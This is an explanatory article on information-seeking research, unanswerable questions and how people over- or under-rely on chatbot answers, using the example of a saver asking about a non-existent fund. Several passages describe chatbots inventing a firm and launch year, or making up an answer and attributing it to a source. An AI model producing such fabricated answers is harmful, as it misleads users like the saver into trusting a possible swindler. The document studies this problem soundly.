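# Asking chatbots questions that may have no answer: information-seeking research and overreliance

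## The difference between seeking information and retrieving it

Information seeking is a person's whole effort to close a gap in what they know, and it may succeed or fail. Information retrieval is the narrower task of finding the items in a given collection that match a query. Information scientists studied both for decades with library catalogues, databases and search engines in mind. Many people now ask chatbots the same questions. Chatbots are programs built on large language models that compose answers in ordinary prose, and they can produce a fluent answer even when the question has none.

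Someone with savings might ask which investment firm launched the Meridian Tidal Income Fund, a plausible-sounding fund that a caller recommended. If no firm ever launched such a fund, the most useful thing this person could learn is that it does not exist, since that would suggest the caller is a swindler. A search engine would probably list pages about other funds with similar names, and after ten minutes of reading them the person might start to wonder whether the fund exists. A chatbot might reply that it knows of no such fund, or it might name a large, respectable firm and a launch year, which would make the person trust the caller more. Experiments are needed to establish how often each reply occurs and whether people can tell a sound reply from an invented one. The underlying difficulty is that the person did not know, when asking, whether the question had an answer.

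### What designers assume and what seekers know

Shah (2017), in *Information Seeking*, treats retrieval as a part of seeking. People can seek information without assuming it exists, whereas retrieval assumes that specific information is available and concerns the methods for getting it. Shah gives the example of the meaning of life, which people seek but may not retrieve.

The assumption is easy to see in the machinery. Marchionini (2004), in *From Information Retrieval to Information Interaction*, describes the traditional retrieval problem as one of matching: the system turns documents and queries into comparable representations and looks for the closest fit. Some early commercial systems described both with terms from a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list of permitted subject words, and looked for overlaps. Later systems turned each document *d* and each query *q* into a list of numbers,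 one weight per term, and ranked the documents by the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

similarity(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

With ordinary term weights, the score ranges from 0, when the query and page share no terms, to 1, when they have the same terms in the same proportions. A strict match on the invented fund's full name would return no results, but a ranked search still returns a list because thousands of pages share "income" and "fund" with the query, and one of them has to come first. The order of the list does not show whether the top page answers the question or is only closer to the query than the others.

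The field's standard measures of success depend on the same assumption, that the collection contains something relevant. Recall is the number of relevant items retrieved divided by the number of relevant items in the collection. If the collection has none, the divisor is zero and recall is undefined. Precision, the share of retrieved items that are relevant, is then zero for every list the system could show, however sensible the list is. An engineer who tunes a system on these two measures therefore learns almost nothing from questions without answers.

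*The Seventeen Theoretical Constructs of Information Searching and Information Retrieval* (Jansen and Rieh, 2010) reports that the computer scientist C. J. van Rijsbergen held in 1979 that retrieval informs users whether information related to their query exists, rather than changing what they know. On that view, finding nothing is a valid result. This conflicts with Shah less than it may seem to, because a reader can draw a conclusion from finding nothing in a catalogue, even if the catalogue was built to find what a library holds. Shah uses Marchionini's definition of information seeking as something people do on purpose to change their state of knowledge. A chatbot's reply changes that state directly, but a reply without sources leaves open whether any document supports it, so the user may not learn whether information related to the query exists.

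### Where the distinction comes from, and what it does not claim

Much of the vocabulary goes back to Gary Marchionini's 1995 book *Information Seeking in Electronic Environments*, from which Jansen and Rieh also take their definition of "search". In the chapter *Information-seeking perspective and framework*, Marchionini (1995) asks readers to imagine looking for the phone number of a business in a foreign city. They would have to work out which sources could help, how to find out whether those sources are available, and how to know that the number is correct. The seeker's task therefore includes doubt about the sources and the correctness of the result. Shah explicitly raises the further question of whether the information exists at all.

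Online reference material often makes a bolder claim, that because seekers do not know whether an answer exists, the process of seeking may itself provide the learning they need. It cites no study to support this, and it combines two claims. The first, that seekers may not know whether an answer exists, describes their situation and hardly needs an experiment. The second is a causal claim that seeking teaches them something, and although there are theories for it, it needs its own evidence.

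The same material tends to pair retrieval with professionals and seeking with laypeople. This pairing has some basis in history, because early retrieval tools were designed for trained users who could write a well-formed query, but it is not a measured difference between the two groups. A professional searcher (someone trained and paid to search), such as a patent examiner, looks for earlier inventions without knowing whether any exist. A lay searcher, who has no such training and usually knows little about the topic, can look up the population of Tokyo confident that someone has published a figure. The distinction is between the assumptions designers build into a tool and the situation of the person using it, and the same person can go from looking up a published fact to asking a question that may have no answer within five minutes.

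Other writers use the same pair of words to distinguish simple tasks from complex ones. *A Re-classification of Information Seeking Tasks and Their Computational Solutions* (2019) classes look-ups as retrieval, and learning and investigating as seeking, and observes that most people use web search engines for all of them. The three activities come from Marchionini and also underlie the idea of exploratory search, in which, according to the review *Unexplored Frontiers* (2023), people may be new to the subject, unsure how to reach their goals, or unsure what the goals are. The saver with the phantom fund does not have this kind of uncertainty, because the saver wants one firm's name. How specific a question is does not determine whether it has an answer. *Unexplored Frontiers* also reports the criticism that exploratory search needs no category of its own because existing models of seeking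 already describe it, but that dispute has little bearing on whether an answer exists.

The precise wording of such questions makes the problem hard for the system to detect too. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (2025), a classification based on people's exchanges with AI systems, divides their information seeking into retrieving known information and discovering unfamiliar content. A direct question of fact, such as the one about Tokyo, counts as retrieval, and the question about the fund would too, because it has the same form. The paper warns against taking such requests at face value, since the person may want to know the answer but may also be testing the system, passing the time or preparing a longer exchange. The wording can also hide doubt about whether something exists, because someone who holds shares in a fund and someone who suspects that the fund is a fraud can type the same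 question.

Research on information seeking does not consistently address failed searches. *Models of the Information Seeking Process* (Hearst, 2009) sets out a standard model in which the searcher queries, inspects the results and reformulates until a satisfactory set turns up, which rather presumes that one will. Westbrook, whose model Shah summarises, added a step called "deciding", which she thought earlier writers had missed. At this step, people stop because they have found what they wanted or because they give up. Someone also has to notice when there is nothing to find. Marchionini argued in 2004 that newer, interactive retrieval puts more of the burden on the human seeker, and called it "both lazy and naïve" to expect a two-word Google query to meet every need. He conceded that people tend to want to be lazy and naïve, and that this is sometimes a sensible trade of effort against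 benefit. A short query is clearly sensible for looking up a simple fact such as the population of Tokyo.

### Kinds of unanswerable question

An unanswerable question has no correct answer. Questions can be unanswerable for different reasons, and the most helpful reply depends on the reason.

| Why there is no answer to give | Example | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| The thing does not exist | Which firm launched the Meridian Tidal Income Fund? | There appears to be no such fund |
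| Another premise is false | In what year did Switzerland adopt the euro? | It did not; it uses the franc |
| Nobody knows yet | What will an ounce of gold cost on 1 January 2040? | Nobody can know; at most, a range with reasons |
| The question is underspecified | How long does a visa take? | Which country, and which visa? |
| The answer lies outside the sources searched | What did my great-grandfather's bakery charge for a loaf in 1911? | Not found; try the family papers or a local archive |

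A false premise is something untrue that a question takes for granted, so the phantom fund technically involves one too. It deserves its own row because of what a search turns up. Anyone who looks up Switzerland's currency will soon read about the franc and learn that the premise is false. But nobody writes articles about a fund that no firm has launched, so someone searching for it finds nothing and can easily explain that away. The fund might be new or small, or the spelling might be off.

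To a searcher, the bakery question looks much like the one about the Meridian fund. The bakery question has a true answer, possibly in a surviving ledger, but the search still finds nothing. A regulator's complete register of authorised funds would have to list the Meridian fund if it were authorised, while no such register covers the price of bread in one shop in 1911. Professional searchers have methods for judging when an empty result means something, but a lay searcher may not know that the register exists. When a chatbot answers from its training alone, the user has no collection to inspect, so "I know of no such fund" is weak evidence that the fund doesn't exist.

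Underspecified questions differ from the other kinds because they have too many answers rather than none. They may also be very common. Nicholas Belkin, an information scientist whose work Shah reviews, supposed that people often cannot fully articulate what they need, so they leave vital parts out of their queries and get inaccurate or incomplete results. A reply of "six weeks" to the visa question can be true of some visa but badly wrong for the person who asked. A question that nobody has been able to answer for a century can suddenly be answered, so any test set of such questions goes out of date.

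### Abstention, hallucination and reliance

A model abstains when it declines to give a substantive answer or responds that there is none. "There is no such fund" is a much stronger reply than "I don't know" because it makes a claim about the world, not just about the model. That claim may be false, for instance when the fund is real but obscure.

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that has no basis in fact or in its sources. If the fund does not exist, any reply that names the firm behind it is a hallucination. The answer "six weeks" is not necessarily one. If a newspaper prints a wrong figure and the model copies it accurately, the figure is not a hallucination, although the user is just as misinformed.

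Those two terms describe the model's output. Overreliance and underreliance describe what the person does with it: overreliance is accepting a system's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting the answer when it is right. To measure them, an experimenter needs questions with a known answer key and a mixture of right and wrong system answers. Participants see the system's answer and then give their own, and the experimenter counts agreement separately for the two sorts:

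overreliance rate = wrong answers accepted / wrong answers shown

underreliance rate = right answers rejected / right answers shown

Measuring overreliance and underreliance separately matters because people who agree with a system equally often can differ on both. Suppose a system answers 40 questions, 30 of them correctly. One participant accepts all 30 right answers and 3 of the 10 wrong ones. Another accepts 27 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones. Both agree with the system 33 times, but the first has an overreliance rate of 30% and an underreliance rate of zero, while the second has rates of 60% and 10%.

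Agreement with a system's answer is an imperfect measure of reliance, because a participant may already have held the same view. Some experimenters therefore ask participants for an answer before showing them the system's, then count how often they switch. The problem nearly disappears with an open question about something that does not exist, because hardly anyone would independently come up with the same made-up firm and launch year.

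Unanswerable questions also change what underreliance looks like. When the fund does not exist, the chatbot should abstain, and a person underrelies by refusing to believe the abstention. The saver might read "there appears to be no such fund", assume that the chatbot has missed something, and reword the question until it names a firm. The saver has then underrelied and overrelied in the same conversation, a sequence that an experiment cannot record if it shows each participant a single fixed answer. Underspecified questions are even harder to score, because the correct answer depends on what the participant had in mind.

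The overreliance rate is the share of wrong answers that people accept. A high rate does not show that people are being foolish. Someone who cannot check answers and accepts everything from a system that is right 95% of the time will be right 95% of the time, but will score 100% on overreliance. Multiplying the overreliance rate by the share of answers that are wrong gives the share of all questions that end in a false belief. At an overreliance rate of 60%, a system that errs on 5 questions in 100 leaves its users with 3 false beliefs. If the same system invented an answer to half of all questions about things that do not exist, and people were no more suspicious of those answers than of others, 30 in 100 such questions would end in a false belief.

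## How seeking is supposed to teach, and what follows for chatbots

Since the 1960s, information scientists have proposed that people learn from several parts of a search, including a conversation with a librarian, the documents they come across, and the confusion they feel before a topic starts to make sense. Any of these might teach someone that their question has no answer, but the evidence for them varies a lot, and most of the people who proposed them were thinking of searchers who want something that exists.

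### Where the teaching happens

Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968) describes four levels of a question. The visceral need is a vague dissatisfaction that the person probably cannot put into words. The conscious need is a rambling mental description of it, and the formalized need is a clear statement. The compromised need is the version the person presents to the library, recast to suit what they think its files can provide. People tend to arrive at an enquiry desk with this last version, and a good librarian works backwards from it to what they need to know. In this model, people learn what their question is by talking about it. Taylor's librarians described someone who only wanted to verify that a place existed but turned out to need information on rat repellents.

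Taylor also had about twenty undergraduates write accounts of their own searches, in which feedback from the library partly replaced the librarian. One student wanted to know how a particular Philco amplifier worked in a particular memory unit. After running out of specific sources, the student asked how to analyse such amplifiers in general. Taylor's instructions gave three options for a dead end: try a new strategy, re-evaluate the question, or decide that it was not worth the trouble. They did not mention concluding that there is no answer. If the saver with the phantom fund followed the student's example, they would read about how income funds work in general and might never find out that this one does not exist.

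The evidence for Taylor's model is thin. Pikas (2007) reviewed the study in *Communication is the Key Skill for Reference Librarians* and found too little detail about how Taylor chose the participants and analysed their accounts to judge whether the results are valid. Taylor had already published the four levels in 1962, crediting them partly to someone else, so they did not come from those accounts.

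*ASK for Information Retrieval* (Belkin, Oddy and Brooks, 1982) offers a reason why people ask for something other than what they need. It proposes that an information need begins with an "anomalous state of knowledge", in which a person recognises that something is wrong or missing in what they know but generally cannot specify what would fix it. Because a query comes from what the searcher does not know and a document sets out what its author knows, Belkin, Oddy and Brooks saw little sense in looking for the document that most resembles the query. They wanted systems to work from a description of the person's problem. They expected the anomaly and the person's view of the problem to change with each exchange, and their model treats those changes as the learning.

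Although they did not draw this conclusion, their hypothesis suggests that an invented answer of the right kind may satisfy people as well as a correct one, because people who cannot specify what would fill a gap have only a rough idea of what the right answer looks like. The saver, for example, expects to hear something like a firm's name and a launch year.

To see whether such a system was feasible, Belkin and colleagues interviewed 27 people, most of them users of a search service at the University of London, and added eight written queries from its files. A program turned each description into a map of associated words. Seventeen of the 27 interviewees returned questionnaires about their maps, and they generally found them adequate. The researchers judged that conventional matching would suit only two of the 35 cases, but they relied on intuition and had not yet built the retrieval system.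 They had also decided not to derive falsifiable predictions from the theory, because they considered it too incomplete and preferred to test a whole system. Their study therefore gives a reason to doubt that queries express needs well, but it did not measure what people learn by searching.

Marcia Bates thought that searchers learn from what they find along the way. *The design of browsing and berrypicking techniques for the online search interface* (Bates, 1989) compares them to people picking berries scattered over many bushes. Each find gives the searcher new ideas, so the question changes along with the search terms. Bates pointed out that the computer scientist Gerard Salton's retrieval experiments did not allow users to change the question after seeing some documents, because the experiments measured how well a system served a fixed need. Researchers who worked that way could not have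 observed the learning that Bates considered typical of real searches.

Bates relied on earlier studies, mostly of academics. In one survey of social science faculty, over 87% said they got references from abstracting journals only occasionally, rarely or never. They relied far more on following up footnotes. Bates suggested that people outside universities search in much the same way, but offered no data on them. Some support came later from O'Day and Jeffries, who interviewed 15 business analysts in 1993. As Hearst reports, they found that the main value of a search was what the analysts learned during it, more than the final results. This is the most direct evidence in the group that seeking teaches, but it comes from professionals describing their usual work, with no comparison group that was given the same results without searching.

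Carol Kuhlthau's *Inside the Search Process* (1991) added feelings to the account. It drew on five studies to describe a search in six stages: initiation, selection, exploration, formulation, collection and presentation. People often become optimistic after selecting a topic. They lose confidence during exploration, when sources contradict one another and what they already believed, and regain it if they form a focused view. Kuhlthau's web page on the model, *Information Search Process*, states the principle that information commonly increases uncertainty in the early stages. This discomfort is useful because it comes from discovering that the first idea was too simple. If a chatbot gives one smooth answer, the user may skip both the discomfort and the discovery, and end up more confident than someone who has learned more.

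Kuhlthau's evidence is the strongest of the group. The last field study covered 385 library users at 21 sites, mostly high school and college students who spent months on a paper. But according to Hearst, half of them never showed signs of reaching a focused view, so a long search doesn't guarantee understanding. The model also describes people with extensive research projects and a deadline, and someone who spends ten minutes looking up a fund may never go through similar stages.

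Writing on exploratory search suggests that people learn partly from the results page. In *Supporting Exploratory Search*, an editorial that argues from familiar experience, White, Kules and colleagues (2006) ask how people could find classical music they would enjoy if they do not know what Beethoven or Berlioz sounds like. They answer that people submit a tentative query and pick up cues from the results. *Information Seeking Support Systems* (2009), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation, lists decision-making among the purposes for which retrieval alone is not enough. That would include the saver, who is deciding whether to trust a caller. The report also notes that people may reject the problem at any point, either to avoid upsetting information or because there is too much information. A longer search therefore gives them more chances to give up as well as to learn.

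### One question, searched and answered

The saver's question goes through Taylor's levels before it reaches the chatbot. It starts as unease after the phone call, becomes a worry about whether the offer is sound, and then becomes a clear question, "Who is behind this fund, and can I trust them?" The saver then types, "Which firm launched the Meridian Tidal Income Fund?" The typed question doesn't mention the caller, who is the best reason to suspect fraud.

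The table traces the question through a search that goes well and compares each step with what happens when a chatbot immediately names a large, respectable firm and gives no sources.

| What happens in the search | What the saver can learn from it | What the chatbot user misses |
|---|---|---|
| The first results are about funds with similar names | Nothing on the page matches the full name | The near misses |
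| The full name in quotation marks returns nothing | The fund has left no trace in this search engine | Any reason to try the exact name |
| A page about a real fund gives its manager, its documents and a registration number | What a real fund normally leaves behind | A standard to compare the answer with |
| The saver now asks how to check a registration | There is a public register | The change of question |
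| The register has no entry for the fund | The fund is probably not authorised, and the caller may be a swindler | The warning |

Many searches would go worse than this, because the saver could explain away the empty result or never hear of the register. None of the models includes a rate for how often lay searchers reach the last row, so the chatbot user loses a series of opportunities whose value depends on how often searchers take them.

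A chatbot that searches the web first may preserve some of these opportunities. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the social problems such systems could cause, describes retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system finds web documents that match the user's query, adds them to the prompt, and asks the model to base its answer on them. For the phantom fund, the documents would again be about other funds, and the user would see them only if the answer mentioned them or the user opened the links. The survey also notes that systems of this kind sometimes make up an answer and attribute it to a source, or make up the source.

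### The case against answering at once

Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*, used this literature to argue against a proposal in *Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021) for search engines built on language models. These would answer questions as a domain expert would, instead of returning a list of documents. According to Shah and Bender, Metzler and colleagues presented this as a research direction and listed a dozen problems to solve first, including getting models to cite sources, treat different perspectives fairly and stop making things up.

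Shah and Bender raised a technical objection and a conceptual one. The technical objection was that language models manipulate the form of language without access to its meaning, so they do not reason even when they get arithmetic right. This objection has held up poorly, since later models do a great deal that it seemed to rule out. The conceptual objection is that people search for many purposes besides getting an answer, and that a system that only gives answers makes it harder for them to work with the results. This objection would also apply to a far more accurate model, but less strongly, because its users would have fewer errors to catch.

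They describe three ways this happens. A single answer seems final, whereas a list of links gives people somewhere to look next. This is especially harmful when the question has a false premise, because answering it implies that the premise is true. Their example is the question "What is the ugliest language in India?" In 2021, Google answered Kannada, which has around 40 million speakers. That answer appeared in a box above the links in Google's ordinary search engine, so the problem they describe can occur without a chatbot.

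Combining several sources into one answer also hides how much the sources differ. Shah and Bender imagine someone who asks for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse without knowing that the right number depends on their insurance or hospital. The web addresses in a list of results would show that different organisations run different lines, so the person might notice that the question is underspecified, even though no page states this. A composed answer could give one number and leave out whom it serves. The University of Washington, where both work, reports that this happened to a friend of Bender's, who waited on hold for a long time to speak to a nurse who could not help.

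Finally, they warn that false answers can create dead ends that are hard to recover from. Taylor's amplifier student knew that the sources had run out and could respond, whereas the saver who has the name of a respectable firm does not know that anything has gone wrong.

Shah and Bender's paper makes an argument and doesn't include an experiment with users. They matched 20 kinds of search intention to different seeking strategies to show how much a dialogue system would fail to support, and they acknowledge that the matching is subjective. They also accept that such a system would seem to handle direct look-ups well. The argument about overreliance depends most on their claim that people are more likely to trust a system that sounds conversational, which comes from two earlier papers by other researchers.

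### The case for dialogue

The same literature can also be used to argue for chatbots. Taylor's librarians helped people by talking to them, and one complained that writing a question down "doesn't help one bit" because there is no feedback. A search box is worse than a letter in this respect, since it encourages people to shorten their question to a few words. Belkin and colleagues began their interviews by inviting people to talk for a few minutes about their research, the problem that led to the search, and the information they hoped to get. People can type all of that into a chatbot. If the saver wrote "Someone phoned me about this fund and I'm uneasy", a competent chatbot could raise the possibility of fraud in its first reply and skip most of the steps in the table.

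Taylor suggested something similar in 1968. ELIZA, an early program that held simple typed conversations, had recently appeared, and Taylor thought a program like it could ask people what they intended to do with the information. He expected the question to make them define and limit their inquiry, which would help even if the program could do little with the reply. Shah and Bender thought in 2022 that a dialogue system able to replace a human specialist would need "science-fiction level advances in technology", but they still included dialogue among the ways their ideal search system would learn what a person was trying to do.

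The disagreement is therefore more about timing than conversation. Taylor distinguished a command, which asks for a specific item that the person assumes will meet their need, from a question, which is open to negotiation. The librarians treated a request as a question even when it sounded like a command. One recommended being "eternally suspicious" that people had not asked for what they wanted. A chatbot that immediately names a firm treats the saver's words as a command. If it first asked where the saver had heard of the fund, it would do much of what Taylor admired.

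### Five predictions

The literature supports five predictions about lay users of chatbots that answer immediately. The people who built the models did not make these predictions, so each one needs a comparison that could prove it wrong.

1. Lay users will not notice that a question has no answer. A web search can produce poor matches and empty pages, and an immediate answer hides them. Searchers miss such signs too, so the prediction fails if chatbot users see through invented answers about as often as searchers with the same question work out that there is nothing to find.

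2. They will stop at the first satisfying answer. The business analysts whom O'Day and Jeffries interviewed stopped when nothing prompted a further search, when they had an "appropriate" amount of material, or when they hit an obstacle such as a market too small to be worth researching. A neat, self-contained answer gives people little reason to continue. Many people stop early with search engines as well, so the comparison has to show that chatbot users stop sooner or with weaker evidence.

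3. They will learn less. If each find changes the question, as Bates argued, people who receive a single answer miss those changes. A test of this has to ask about the surrounding topic as well as the answer itself. It should also record how long each group took, because someone who saves nine minutes could spend them learning something else.

4. All this is worse for people unfamiliar with the topic. Norman's general model of how people carry out tasks implies, as Hearst explains, that those who know less about a task are worse at setting goals and at judging the results. An experienced investor might know about the register and find the invented answer odd. The prediction is that novices accept more invented answers than experts do. Whether novices also lose more by switching from a search engine to a chatbot is less clear, because Kuhlthau's students had trouble judging the relevance of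 results while they were still exploring a topic.

5. Restoring signs of absence reduces overreliance. A chatbot could report that a search for the exact name returned nothing, or show the closest matches and explain how they differ. An experimenter can add such signs and leave the rest of the answer unchanged, which makes this the most direct test of whether their absence causes the problem. The experimenter also has to measure underreliance, in case the signs just make people reject everything.

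### Why people would believe the answer

The models imply at most that the chatbot user has no independent test of the answer, not that the user will believe it. If a stranger at a bus stop told the saver which firm ran the fund, the saver would have no test either, but would probably not invest because of it. Concluding that chatbot users will over-rely on answers requires further premises about whom people trust and how much effort they will make.

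In 1983, the librarian and philosopher Patrick Wilson described cognitive authority, the influence a source has on people's beliefs because they consider it credible. People get most of their knowledge of the world at second hand, and they give some sources more of this authority than others. It comes in degrees and covers particular subjects, and a source can have it without deserving it. A user who has found a chatbot right about the population of Tokyo and a dozen similar matters may then trust it about obscure investment funds. Sadeddine and colleagues say that the public has adopted language models enthusiastically, often knowing little about their flaws. If users were generally suspicious of chatbots, the same missing test would lead to underreliance.

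The principle of least effort, associated with the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, is that people tend to choose whatever they expect to take the least work. Taylor cited research in which ease of access to an information system mattered more than the amount or quality of information in it. One of his librarians estimated that only 1% of the chemists and engineers at the firm evaluated conflicting figures for themselves. The others took the first number on the pile, averaged them all, or chose the one that best fitted their own. This was one person's guess, but it describes trained professionals, decades before chatbots, who had the conflicting papers in front of them.

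Satisficing, a term the economist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s, means accepting the first option that meets some standard instead of looking for the best one. It explains why a search ends even when continuing would be easy. The saver, for example, wanted the name of a firm, and the chatbot gave one. Information foraging theory, which Pirolli and Card published in 1999, is similar, but according to Hearst it assumes that search strategies evolve towards getting the most valuable information for the effort, whereas a satisficer does not need to consider what else they might find.

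A simple inequality shows how trust and effort combine for someone who does weigh it up. Let *p* be the probability the user gives to the answer being right, *d* the chance that a check would expose a wrong answer, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of the check. It is worth checking when

(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the saver could lose £10,000 and a check would expose a false answer eight times out of ten. If the saver is 95% sure of the chatbot's answer, the check is worth £400, which easily justifies ten minutes' work. If the saver is 99.9% sure, the check is worth £8, and many people would not bother. Someone who does not know about the register may think a check would expose a false answer only one time in ten. At 95% confidence, that person would value the check at £50.

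The models of seeking mainly concern *d* and *c*. With a search engine, the saver can spot the first signs of trouble with almost no extra effort, because they have to read the list of results anyway. After a chatbot's answer, checking is a separate task that the saver has to decide to do. The models do not supply *p*, and the predictions depend on it to different degrees. The third prediction could hold even if users distrusted everything a chatbot told them, since they would still miss what they might have learned along the way. The first two hold only if users find the answer credible enough to accept, and adding signs of absence can reduce overreliance only among people who were relying on the answer.

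## How searchers find out that no answer exists

People who use a catalogue or a search engine have four main signs that a question has no answer: the search returns nothing, the results match the question poorly, rewording the search doesn't help, or the sources contradict one another. If a chatbot's answer hides these signs, how much that matters depends on how reliable they were, and all four also occur when an answer exists.

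### Why a failed search proves little

An empty result shows that no document in the collection contains the words of the query, but a document on the subject may use other words. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) describes a case from a large lawsuit. The defence lawyers wanted everything about an accident, so the queries contained the word "accident" and some relevant names. People critical of the event called it an accident, but those who might have been to blame wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty", and the minutes of one meeting opened with "We all know why we're here".

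Blair and Maron also searched for documents about "trap correction". It appeared as "wire warp" in some documents, "shunt correction system" in others, and the "air truck" in papers about tests in another city. Its inventor called it the "Roman circle method". After tracing these names for more than 40 hours, they stopped because they ran out of time, with no reason to think they had found them all.

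Longer, more exact queries are more likely to return nothing. If a system returns only documents that contain every word of the query, it finds a relevant document only when the searcher thinks of each word and the document contains it. Blair and Maron worked through a five-word query in which both of these chances are 0.7 for every word. If the chances are independent, the query finds 0.7¹⁰, or just under 3%, of the relevant documents. With chances of 0.5, it finds about one in a thousand. Modern search engines correct spelling and recognise synonyms, so this applies less to an ordinary web search, but it still applies to a phrase in quotation marks. If the caller said "Meridian Tidal Income Fund" and the real product were the "Meridian Tidal Income Trust", the saver's exact search would return nothing even though the investment existed.

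Poor matches are harder to interpret because a ranked search nearly always returns a list, and the searcher has to judge how bad it is. To help with this, Tucker (2020), in *Getting to great matches in Google Search*, announced a message for searches where Google had found no particularly good matches, and described it as a signal that "we probably haven't found what you're looking for". To measure how often such messages appear, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, took 1.4 million queries that people had shared as links on social media and ran them all in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. About 1% produced a warning banner of any type, and nearly all of these banners were the message about poor matches. Query length was the feature most strongly associated with that message, so whether it appears partly reflects how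 people phrase a question. Robertson and colleagues did not check how often there was in fact nothing to find when the message appeared.

Most people respond to a poor list of results by rewording the query. *Adaptive Search Behavior* (Smith, 2010) calls a list that does not meet the searcher's need a "query failure", and notes that people often encounter one unless their need is common and simple. A single failure is weak evidence that no answer exists, because successful searches can include failures too. A series of failures should be stronger evidence, but only if the queries differ enough to be separate attempts. *How Far Will You Go?* (Wu, 2014) reviews research on when people stop searching and reports a finding by Hassan and colleagues that queries in unsuccessful searches tend to resemble each other more than those in successful ones.

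According to Wu, Paul Kantor proposed in 1987 that searchers will tolerate a greater number of useless documents when they are more confident of finding something. Someone who is sure that the fund exists would keep searching and blame the failures on bad luck.

Sources may disagree because nobody knows the answer, as with the price of gold in 2040, or because the question is underspecified, as with the visa. But one of the sources may also be out of date, and experts disagree even about questions that do have answers. For *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) hired professional fact-checkers to rate news articles. The fact-checkers' agreement was only 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between websites is not reliable either, because low-quality news sites often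 reuse each other's stories.

### Stopping rules for professionals

Patent examiners also search without knowing whether there is anything to find. They look for "prior art", earlier publications and products that would show that an invention is not new. Under paragraph 15.61 of the World Intellectual Property Organization's *PCT International Search and Preliminary Examination Guidelines*, examiners should stop when their chance of finding anything else relevant is "very low" for the effort required. This rule resembles the inequality for deciding whether to check a chatbot's answer, which also weighs the chance of finding something against the effort of looking.

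Examiners may also stop once they have found documents that clearly show that the whole claimed invention lacks novelty. Examiners should continue if the documents cover only some versions of it. One document can establish that prior art exists, but an examiner who finds none can only say that more searching is unlikely to be worthwhile.

Under the guidelines, an examiner who finds few or no relevant patents should also consider widening the search to databases of other literature. In exceptional cases, the examiner may find no relevant documents at all. The examiner records which subject classes the search covered and, depending on the patent office, the databases and exact queries, so that examiners in other countries can interpret the search and rely on it. By contrast, a saver who tells a relative "I looked it up and found nothing" has usually kept no such record, so the relative cannot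 tell whether the search included the regulator's register.

The rule's main weakness is that it gives no figure for "very low" and no method of estimating the probability, so examiners have to use what they have already seen to judge what is still missing.

### What the lawyers missed

Blair and Maron tested how well people make that judgement. They studied searches on IBM's STAIRS, a system that searched the full text of just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, that the defence had collected for the lawsuit. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case and the system turned the requests into queries and sent back what they found. The lawyers could ask for as many further searches as they liked, and a request was complete only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were satisfactory. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75%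 of the relevant documents.

Blair and Maron looked for what the searches had missed by drawing random samples from parts of the collection they expected to be rich in relevant material. The lawyers judged these documents without knowing that they came from outside their own results. Average recall was 20% across the 40 requests used for the calculation, with a range of 2.8% to 78.7%. The true figures may have been lower because the samples covered only part of the collection.

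The lawyers were astonished, but they had had reason to think the system worked well, because on average 79% of the documents they received were relevant. They could recognise an important document when they saw one, but nobody could remember 350,000 pages well enough to notice what was missing. When a lawyer repeated five of the searches in person, average recall was 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

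*STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) adds background that makes the result more credible, since both the company that used STAIRS and IBM would have preferred a much better figure. The lawsuit was worth $237 million and concerned the construction of San Francisco's BART rail system. The company had other lawsuits pending and wanted its opponents to believe that it had excellent control of its documents, while IBM claimed that internal studies showed recall of 80 to 90%. Gerard Salton, whose retrieval experiments Bates criticised, responded that the measured performance was typical of working systems and rather good, which would mean that the lawyers had unrealistic expectations of an ordinary system.

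Relevant documents existed for every request in the calculation, so the study did not test whether the lawyers could recognise a question without an answer. It does suggest how to judge an empty result. Suppose a search has a 20% chance of finding each relevant document, independently of the others. If there is only one such document, the search will miss it 80% of the time. If there are twenty, it will miss them all only about 1% of the time. An empty result is therefore stronger evidence against something that would normally leave many traces. It is better evidence that an investment fund does not exist, since a fund would normally have a manager, a prospectus and a register entry, than that there is no record of the price of a loaf in 1911. Assuming independence makes missing all twenty documents look less likely than it is, because one wrong search word can miss a whole group of documents,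 as "accident" did.

### How other people decide they have looked enough

In *Users' stopping behaviors and estimates of recall*, Dostert and Kelly (2009) studied similar judgements in a laboratory. Wu reports that their participants most often stopped searching on intuition. Some also stopped because the same articles kept appearing or because relevant ones became rarer. When they stopped, participants believed they had found between 51 and 60% of the relevant information, but they had found 7.35%. The lawyers' error was smaller, but they searched a different collection for a different purpose, so comparing the two studies cannot show that professionals are better at estimating how much they have found.

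People's stated reasons for stopping a search are mostly about themselves or what they have already found. Agosto's 2002 study, which Wu also reviews, found that young people ended web searches when they had an acceptable site, and also when they were bored, physically uncomfortable, short of time or seeing the same information again. In 1973 the information scientist William Cooper distinguished between stopping at a satisfaction point, after enough useful documents, and at a frustration point, after too many useless ones. If no answer exists, a searcher who doesn't accept a wrong one can only stop at the frustration point. But that point depends on the searcher's patience, and an impatient person will reach it just as quickly when the answer is on the next page.

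In research on decision-making, Nickles, Curley and Benson (1995) identified four more specific rules that people used to decide when to stop gathering information for predictions of house sales and interest rates. People stopped when they had covered every item on a mental list, when they had reached some threshold of information, when they were no longer learning anything new, or when their overall picture had stopped changing. Someone whose question has no answer will probably not complete the list. They may well stop learning anything new, but that also happens to people who keep repeating one bad query. Studies of systems analysts found that less experienced analysts relied more on noticing that nothing was changing. If lay searchers do the same, they are using the rules most likely to make them mistake a failed search for a missing answer.

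Wu's own experiment suggests that people also give themselves few chances to notice near misses. In it, 48 people did six open-ended tasks, with varying numbers of relevant results on the first page. People examined more documents and went further down the list when more of the results were relevant, and left sooner when fewer were. Leaving early is sensible if a better query would help, but it means that people spend the least time on the pages that could show them that nothing matches.

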